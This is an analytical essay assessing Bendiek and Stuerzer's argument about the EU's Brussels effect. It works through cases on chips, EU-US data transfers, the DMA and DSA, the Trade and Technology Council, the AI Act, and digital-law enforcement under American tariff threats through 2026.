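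Both the article and the earlier SWP Comment wrongly state that the US CHIPS Act passed in June 2020. Members of Congress introduced a bill that month, on 11 June according to the article's own reference list. Congress authorised a programme in January 2021 but did not fund it until the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed on 9 August 2022. Both texts also describe the American plan as one for research on chip design, but the 2022 law set aside 39 billion dollars to subsidise manufacturing, so it competed with Europe for the same factories. The SWP Comment suggested that careful use of the Brussels effect could help to avoid a subsidy race, but rules on market access give the EU no obvious way to stop another government from spending.

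### Data transfers to the United States

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries without an adequacy decision, the Commission's finding that a country's data protection is good enough. In July 2020 the Court of Justice of the EU struck down the Commission's decision on Privacy Shield, the arrangement that covered transfers to American companies. The judgment is known as Schrems II because the Austrian activist Max Schrems, whose complaint against Facebook led to it, had already ended an earlier arrangement, Safe Harbour, in 2015.

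No working replacement existed when Bendiek and Stuerzer wrote. The US and the EU had announced an agreement in principle in March 2022, which critics called useless. Companies could still use standard contract clauses, but they had to check case by case whether the data would be safe. The Austrian data protection authority had banned Google Analytics.

The article treats this as confirming the argument "ex negativo", that is, through the absence of the expected effect. The Europeans had not agreed among themselves, so the Commission lacked a credible mandate and negotiated agreements that nobody trusted. According to the article, a replacement first required a joint European effort, which the SWP Comment had described as "only achievable through deepened integration".

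Schrems's organisation, noyb, explains the failures differently. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, it says the European Court of Justice annulled both arrangements because of American surveillance laws and the lack of legal remedies in the United States. noyb is a party to the dispute, but its account matches the judgment on this point. The court found that American surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge them. Unanimous agreement among the 27 member states would not have changed those programmes or given Europeans a way to challenge them.

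Later events support noyb's explanation. In October 2022 President Biden issued an executive order that limited signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate, and his administration created a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints from Europeans. The Commission then prepared a new adequacy decision, which it adopted on 10 July 2023 despite a European Parliament resolution against adoption that May. The resulting EU-US Data Privacy Framework needed no new EU law and no deeper integration, so the article's claim about what a replacement required proved wrong within six months of publication.

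The case better supports another part of the theory, Schelling's point that a negotiator benefits from a constraint he cannot remove. The judgment meant that the Commission could not lawfully accept the old American terms, and the United States changed its intelligence rules to keep data flowing. That is a considerable concession for a government to make on national security. But the constraint came from judges applying the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the GDPR, and had little to do with how laboriously the member states had negotiated. The war in Ukraine may also have helped, since it gave both sides a reason to settle old disputes.

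#### Meta's threat to leave

The article says that Meta backed down from its threat to withdraw Facebook and Instagram and "had to adapt its terms to European standards". But Meta kept sending European data to the United States, and in May 2023 the Irish data protection authority fined it 1.2 billion euros for this and ordered it to suspend the transfers. Two months later, the new framework gave Meta a legal basis to continue them.

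Meta could not have solved its problem by rewriting its terms of service, because American law allowed intelligence agencies to demand the data. A solution required either changing American rules or keeping the data in Europe and out of reach of American authorities.

#### The framework in court

The Data Privacy Framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating organisations (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, had asked the EU's General Court to annul it, but the court refused on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not yet ruled. He disputes the independence of the Data Protection Review Court and objects to American agencies collecting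 data in bulk without prior authorisation.

The US Supreme Court created a newer problem on 29 June 2026, when it upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The FTC enforces the privacy promises that American companies make under the framework, and EU law requires independent oversight. noyb counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC. It also points out that the review court's independence depends on an executive order that President Trump can change at any time.

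The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Officials on both sides told a conference in November that the ruling did not threaten it. Duball reports that Louisa Klingvall of the Commission said the ruling mainly affected the commercial side of the framework rather than access by government agencies. Schrems has announced another challenge but had not filed it by the time of the conference. Given Schrems's record, Rath (2026), in *Datentransfers in die USA*, advises European companies to consider alternatives now.

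If the court annuls the framework, Bendiek and Stuerzer will have been right that it lacked legal certainty. But the court would probably again base its decision on American surveillance and American institutions. The annulment would support their explanation only if disagreement within Europe had led the Commission to accept weaker terms than it could otherwise have obtained.

#### The missing American privacy law

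The article cites press reports from 2018 for the large companies' joint call for a federal privacy law. Congress had not passed such a law by June 2026, when a House subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* describes a federal standard as "long-elusive".

Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that the bill's supporters promoted it as an American alternative to Europe's regulations. "We're not competing with Europe to regulate," said Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the full committee, as quoted in IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026). He said the competition was with China, to innovate.

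Supporters argued that 22 different state privacy laws make compliance difficult for companies that operate nationwide, while critics said that the bill would weaken the stronger state laws and favour large technology companies. This suggests that the companies' call in 2018 also had a domestic reason, since California passed its own privacy law in June of that year and gave them cause to want a single national standard. European rules may have made such a standard easier for them to accept, but their lobbying for a federal law doesn't necessarily mean that they wanted a European one.

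### Can the argument fail?

Bendiek and Stuerzer find support for their argument in each of these cases, although the EU had reached very different levels of agreement.

| Case | Agreement inside the EU when they wrote | Result abroad | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G | A voluntary toolbox, which some members applied only in part | Intel announces an investment | Unity made the EU credible |
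| Chips | Continuing disputes and a delayed law | Intel announces the same investment | Debate signals commitment, and delay shows that consensus-based decision-making works |
| Data transfers | No agreed replacement for Privacy Shield | No trusted deal | Lack of consensus cost the EU credibility |

Arguing *ex negativo* is legitimate, since a case with neither agreement nor influence fits the theory that agreement produces influence. But disagreement counts as a sign of strength in the chips case and as a cause of weakness in the data case. If disagreement can count as either, the theory can fit almost any result.

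They could reply that the two disputes were at different stages. The Commission had proposed a chips law and members shared its broad aim, whereas nobody had a workable design for data transfers. The distinction is reasonable, but researchers need a criterion they can apply before they know the result, such as how many governments supported a measure, how long the talks took or how often the EU later amended it.

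A foreign concession made while the EU was openly divided would count against the argument. The Data Privacy Framework comes close, because Washington acted before the Europeans had settled their differences and the Parliament's opposition did not stop the deal. Evidence that companies respond in the same way to governments with no comparable process of consensus, as Intel did in Ohio, would also count against it. The internal half of the loop would be in doubt if records of Council negotiations showed that governments compromised for domestic reasons and hardly mentioned influence abroad.

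Researchers can look for such evidence in the ongoing talks on revising the Cybersecurity Act. The loop would have its first well-documented example if governments accepted a strict deadline for removing equipment because they expected other countries to follow a common European rule. If they keep weakening the draft to avoid Chinese retaliation, then foreign pressure is determining what Europeans can agree on.

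## What did the authors expect of the Trade and Technology Council, and what happened?

The European Commission proposed the Trade and Technology Council in mid-2020, after years of trade disputes with the first Trump administration. The US government showed little interest until Joe Biden took office. The council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021 and set up ten working groups. They covered technology standards, clean technology, supply chains, communications security, data and platforms, misuse of technology, export controls, investment screening, digital tools for small firms, and global trade problems.

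Bendiek and Stürzer wrote their March 2022 SWP Comment as advice for the Council's second meeting. They argued that European citizens, companies and public administrations rely on American technology every day, while American companies need the European market to keep growing. They concluded that the companies would have to cooperate with the EU and comply with its rules. But mutual dependence also lets each side threaten the other, and a ministry that loses its cloud provider is in trouble much sooner than a company that loses a quarter of its sales.

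They advised the EU to:

- hold to the framework of the DSA and DMA, and let companies and the American government help to work out the details;
- keep the door open for talks on how it designates gatekeepers;
- agree internally first, above all on a replacement for Privacy Shield, so that it could negotiate with a credible mandate;
- seek common rules with the United States against chip features that allow espionage or sabotage, with equal certification on both sides;
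- consider admitting Canada, a fellow democracy with resources that both sides need.

The closest they came to recommending a threat was to suggest that the EU remind Washington of Huawei's exclusion from European networks when trying to protect its citizens' data from American intelligence agencies.

Two facts made the advice on the DSA and DMA hard to follow. In Pittsburgh both sides had declared that the council's work would not affect their freedom to regulate, so the council was a poor place to bargain over a law. The Comment also called both laws "already in place" while the Parliament and the Council of Ministers were still negotiating them. No fixed text bound the Commission until they settled the DMA on 24 March 2022 and the DSA on 23 April.

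### The dispute over gatekeepers

The two laws are the third of the four cases in the 2023 article. Bendiek and Stuerzer explain that the DMA threatens how large marketplaces earn money. Customers can find a small trader on a marketplace and then buy from it directly, often for less. The platforms argued that they therefore had to promote their own products, but the DMA bans gatekeepers from favouring such products.

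American officials believed the EU was targeting American companies, and they wanted a broader definition of gatekeeper. Some observers wanted the EU to concentrate on companies with little competition, such as Google, which has almost 90 per cent of the European market. The final law moved away from the American position by covering a smaller group of companies than the Commission had proposed. Legislators raised the thresholds from 6.5 billion euros in annual European turnover or 65 billion in market value to 7.5 billion and 75 billion.

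Bendiek and Stuerzer expected the rules to reach eBay and Alibaba as well as Amazon and Meta. By spring 2026 the Commission had designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Küsters (2026), in *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, counts six of the seven as American. The criteria apply to companies of any nationality, but the Americans were right that they would mostly affect American companies.

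American policymakers also objected on security grounds to the DMA's requirement that gatekeepers let users install apps from outside Apple's and Google's official stores. They warned that unvetted apps could carry malicious software. The EU kept the requirement and allowed gatekeepers to take proportionate security measures. In March 2024 Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores, but only in the EU. It did the same in Japan in December 2025, when a similar Japanese law took full effect. App stores were therefore divisible in Bradford's sense, and Apple allowed rival stores outside the EU only where another legislature required it.

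Companies lobbied hard while the EU was drafting the laws. Microsoft accepted the DMA in principle but asked for more guidance, and Bendiek and Stuerzer suspect it wanted guidance that would leave its business model largely intact. Inside the Commission, Thierry Breton and Margrethe Vestager fought over how to approach the two laws. Bendiek and Stuerzer again see it as a strength that such disagreements are public.

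Bendiek and Stuerzer's main claim about this case is that the EU set the agenda by proposing the laws first: "The EU acted, and companies are now reacting with lobbying efforts." They are right about the agenda, since no American draft was close to passing and American companies and officials had to argue about a European one. But lobbying shows only that a law matters to a company. To show that the EU came out ahead, they would need to compare the drafts with the final texts and trace who obtained which changes.

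The Comment also expressed hope that a parallel American debate on antitrust law would help the EU. A Senate committee approved two bills on large platforms in early 2022, but neither got a vote in the full Senate before that Congress ended.

### Six meetings

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the council's priorities. *Die digitale Souveränität der EU ist umstritten* (Bendiek and Stürzer 2022), the German version of the Comment, already mentions the invasion. By the time the council met near Paris in May 2022, it had become useful for coordinating export controls against Russia. It met again in Maryland in December 2022, in Luleå in May 2023, in Washington in January 2024 and in Leuven on 4 and 5 April 2024.

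The council produced some practical results. In December 2022 the two sides agreed to warn each other of disruptions in the chip supply chain and to share information about their chip subsidies, and in Leuven they extended both arrangements for three years. Sharing this information addressed the subsidy race that had worried Bendiek and Stürzer, though it did not limit what either side could spend. The two sides did not agree on common certification for secure chips. The closest they came was a plan in January 2024 to work towards recognising each other's cybersecurity requirements for internet-connected products. Canada never joined the council, and the EU set up a separate digital partnership with it in 2023.

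The council also adopted principles on protecting minors online and giving researchers access to platform data. The DSA covers both subjects, which is fair evidence for Bendiek and Stuerzer's claim about the agenda. But the principles were voluntary and did not address the dispute over gatekeepers.

The council has not met since the Leuven meeting. In January 2025 the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* described it as widely thought to have lost momentum and unlikely to survive Trump's second term. Neither side appears to have formally dissolved the council, but the two sides now argue about digital rules mainly in trade talks.

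#### Artificial intelligence

The Comment treated the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021, as a model of how the Brussels effect would work in the council. Bendiek and Stürzer argued that companies would seek cooperation because they could not be sure that their AI products would meet European requirements and could hardly grow without Europe. They wrote that the debate over the proposal had already led to a working group that would help specify the act's broad wording. In fact, the council handled AI mainly in its group on technology standards, which had no authority over the text of an EU law.

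In December 2022 the group published a roadmap for measuring trustworthy AI, followed by a shared list of definitions. In Luleå the two sides announced work on a voluntary code of conduct, which contributed to the code the G7 adopted in October 2023. In Leuven they arranged for the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute to talk regularly. None of this was binding, and President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of his second term.

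Companies have cooperated with the EU more than the US government has. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, while Meta refused. This fits the Comment's reasoning about market access quite well.

The act has proved less fixed than the argument about political capital suggests. It entered into force in August 2024, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The Commission said it had proposed a delay partly because technical standards were not finished, so American pressure was at most one cause.

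### Enforcement under tariff threats

President Trump signed a memorandum on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, that according to Küsters told his trade representative to treat foreign rules aimed at American technology companies as trade irritants. A second memorandum, on 21 February, named EU digital regulation. EUISS (2025), the EU's security think tank, describes a "barrage" of tariff threats against governments that had adopted content rules or antitrust laws, with the EU as the chief target.

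The Commission was then about to decide its first DMA cases. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, thought the fines might be modest because of the American threats, and argued against giving in to them. The main fines of 2025 were as follows.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | Apple | DMA | 500 million euros |
| 23 April 2025 | Meta | DMA | 200 million euros |
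| 5 September 2025 | Google | EU competition law | 2.95 billion euros |
| 5 December 2025 | X | DSA | 120 million euros |

The Commission fined Apple for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its store, and Meta for making users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, and these came to less than 0.2 per cent. Bruegel's prediction was right, although the fines could also have been low because these were first offences under a new law.

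In July 2025 the EU accepted an American tariff of 15 per cent on most of its exports. A framework agreement in August included a commitment "to address unjustified digital trade barriers", according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Within days Trump threatened new tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. He called for the repeal of the European ones, according to IRIS's *Trump, Brussels and the Digital Giants* (2025).

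In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the United States barred Breton and four members of organisations that combat online hate from entering the country (Simpere, 2026, *Inside the far-right network targeting Europe’s digital rules*). The EU has an instrument for retaliating against economic coercion, but the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, notes that the EU had not used it.

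The Commission found that Google favoured its own services in search results but did not impose a fine. The most serious allegation is that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen stopped a billion-euro penalty, apparently to avoid American retaliation. Tagesspiegel Background's *Von der Leyen's DMA policy jeopardizes Europe's sovereignty*, a commentary by an anti-monopoly campaigner, cites press reports to this effect and adds that the Commission had agreed to a "dialogue" with Washington on digital laws. Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), flatly denied giving in to pressure. "Don't believe the rumours," she told the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs implore European Commission to toughen up implementation of Digital Markets Act*.

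The Commission continued its work on Google. On 27 January 2026 it opened two proceedings to specify what the company must do to give rival AI services access to Android and to share search data. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, complains that the proceedings go far beyond earlier enforcement. On 28 April the Commission published its first review of the DMA and concluded that the law needed no revision for now.

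The EU thus followed Bendiek and Stürzer's advice to hold to the framework, at least in the text of the DMA. Their advice to keep talking about gatekeepers has proved riskier. The Commission still decides which case to take first, how long to investigate and how large a fine to propose, and American pressure is most likely to influence those decisions.

#### Is enforcement negotiable?

Küsters, who heads the digital division of the Centre for European Policy (cep), tried to measure whether enforcement had changed. He used a database of official DMA documents to compare the ten and a half months before Trump's inauguration, starting when the duties first applied in March 2024, with the sixteen and a half months after it. The Commission's overall output rose from 3.44 to 4.05 documents a month. But formal decisions fell 37 per cent, from 1.34 to 0.85 a month, while press releases rose 42 per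 cent. Records of workshops with outside groups dropped from twelve to four.

The fall in the rate of decisions is based on small numbers. The rates imply about 14 decisions in each period, and the second period was six months longer, so a few more decisions in it would have erased much of the difference. Küsters writes that the database is selective and that his figures do not prove political influence. The rate may have fallen because enforcement of the law moved from an early phase with many formal steps to slower investigations, or because the Commission has too few staff.

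His legal argument is stronger. The EU treaties require the Commission to act independently. It may set priorities among cases, but a court could annul a decision that it took mainly for reasons unrelated to the law, such as managing trade relations. This gives the Commission a good answer to Washington, because it can say that it has no right to overlook a confirmed violation in exchange for a lower tariff. That answer is less convincing if everyone believes that the Commission delays cases to manage trade relations, and delay is hard to prove in court. Küsters wants to move enforcement to an independent authority and warns that doubts about the DMA could spread to the AI Act.

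Velliet (2026), writing for the French institute Ifri, similarly argues that any concession would weaken the EU's credibility and encourage instability. Bendiek and Stuerzer would presumably agree, since in their account political capital consists largely of the belief that European rules will last. But Velliet also describes an American strategy of "cultivating resistance" inside Europe with the help of far-right lawmakers, businesses and non-governmental organisations. An open political process offers many opportunities for such a strategy, a drawback that Bendiek and Stuerzer do not consider when they praise transparency.

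Pressure from abroad has not clearly united the member states either. Küsters mentions reports that Germany wanted milder enforcement, and notes that tariff threats against aircraft, farm products and luxury goods make France less willing to seek a confrontation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) found that trade pressure, national demands for deregulation and splits in the Parliament were reshaping enforcement. Some of the demands for deregulation came from worries about Europe's weak growth and would have existed without Trump. Members of the European Parliament, by contrast, seem to have become more concerned with compliance, judging by ten written questions. Until September 2025 they mostly asked whether the DMA was harming businesses, and from November they asked whether companies were obeying it.

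### Is the Brussels effect fading?

Zach Meyers, who wrote the Centre for European Reform's paper, thinks the sources of the Brussels effect are largely intact. In his view, a market's influence depends on how much it imports, and the EU takes about 30 per cent of the world's services imports, more than any other economy. Apple earns 24 per cent of its revenue in Europe. A manufacturer shut out of Europe can ship its goods elsewhere, but an online service usually already has access to the rest of the world, so it cannot make up the loss there. The US also has no federal standard to compete with the European ones.

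Meyers sees bad law-making as the greater danger. The EU has passed more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, often in a hurry, and companies have less reason to extend a rule worldwide if it annoys their customers. Meta, for example, created a paid version of Facebook and Instagram in response to European privacy law but did not offer it in other markets. Meyers also pointed out that Apple had withheld its AI features from the EU. Apple released them on European iPhones a few months later, which fits his account of the EU market's pull better than his warning about bad laws.

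One of his observations supports Bendiek and Stuerzer more directly than most of their own evidence does. He writes that foreign governments copy EU laws partly because the laws have to suit 27 countries with very different legal systems and levels of development. If so, reaching a compromise helps a law spread abroad by making it easier to adapt. Bendiek and Stuerzer's own explanation relies more on the compromise being hard to undo.

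Matti Ylönen, a political economist in Helsinki, objects that Bradford's theory considers influence in only one direction. His paper *Reconceptualizing the Brussels Effect amidst the looming tech oligarchy* adds the power of companies and foreign states to influence, weaken or derail EU rules at every stage from drafting to enforcement. Outsiders can do little about the size of the European market or the immobility of its consumers, but they can flood officials with misleading information or hire them away, weaken strict standards through lawsuits, and use trade policy to discourage companies from applying one rule everywhere. Companies may also lobby for European-style laws elsewhere while trying to dilute their content, as he argues they did with the GDPR.

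Ylönen's version explains events since 2025 better than Bendiek and Stuerzer's or that of Meyers, who wrote before Trump returned to office. In their case study of the DSA and DMA, Bendiek and Stuerzer took lobbying as a sign that Europe was setting the agenda, but for Ylönen it may be how others change the rules Europe exports. However, his framework is broad enough to fit almost any outcome, and it does not predict when outside pressure will succeed.

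### Bendiek's work since 2025

Bendiek has restated her argument since January 2025 but does not appear to have revised it. In their chapter on the EU and India, Bendiek and Scholz cite the 2023 article for the loop between the internal and external sides of the Brussels Effect. They add that the EU is "exporting" its idea of ethical AI, and that global companies will have to adapt their products or give up the European market. The chapter appeared in German in October 2025, in Hilpert and Lohmann's edited volume *Mehr Macht, weniger Markt* (2025), and in English in April 2026.

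The chapter describes American cloud companies' dependence on the European market as a significant source of EU power in earlier disputes over data protection. It does not discuss tariff threats, DMA enforcement or the end of the EU-US council's meetings. The only Trade and Technology Council Bendiek and Scholz discuss is the one the EU set up with India in 2023.

Most of Bendiek's other recent work is about cyberattacks, deterrence and infrastructure. In their August 2026 paper on Arctic cables, Bendiek and Holste do not mention the Brussels effect. They recommend partnerships in Europe and the North Atlantic, "particularly with Canada". Bendiek and Stürzer had wanted to bring Canada into a forum with the United States, whereas Bendiek and Holste present the EU's response to American claims on Greenland as an example of European unity.

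Her view of consensus also depends on the field. In 2024 she published two articles, listed on her SWP profile, that favour majority decisions over national vetoes in foreign and security policy. Most digital laws already pass by majority, so this is consistent with the 2023 article. But it suggests that she values negotiating a compromise more than each government's power to block one.

Some of Bendiek's colleagues at SWP assume open conflict with Washington. SWP's *WebMonitor Cybersicherheit und Digitalpolitik* (2026) lists a study by Alexandra Paulus and others on technology and cybersecurity policy "without, against, with" Washington. A collective SWP study (2026) calls for a European technology policy that is resilient and able to withstand conflict. Bendiek may share these views, but she does not adopt them in the chapter with Scholz or the paper on the Arctic.
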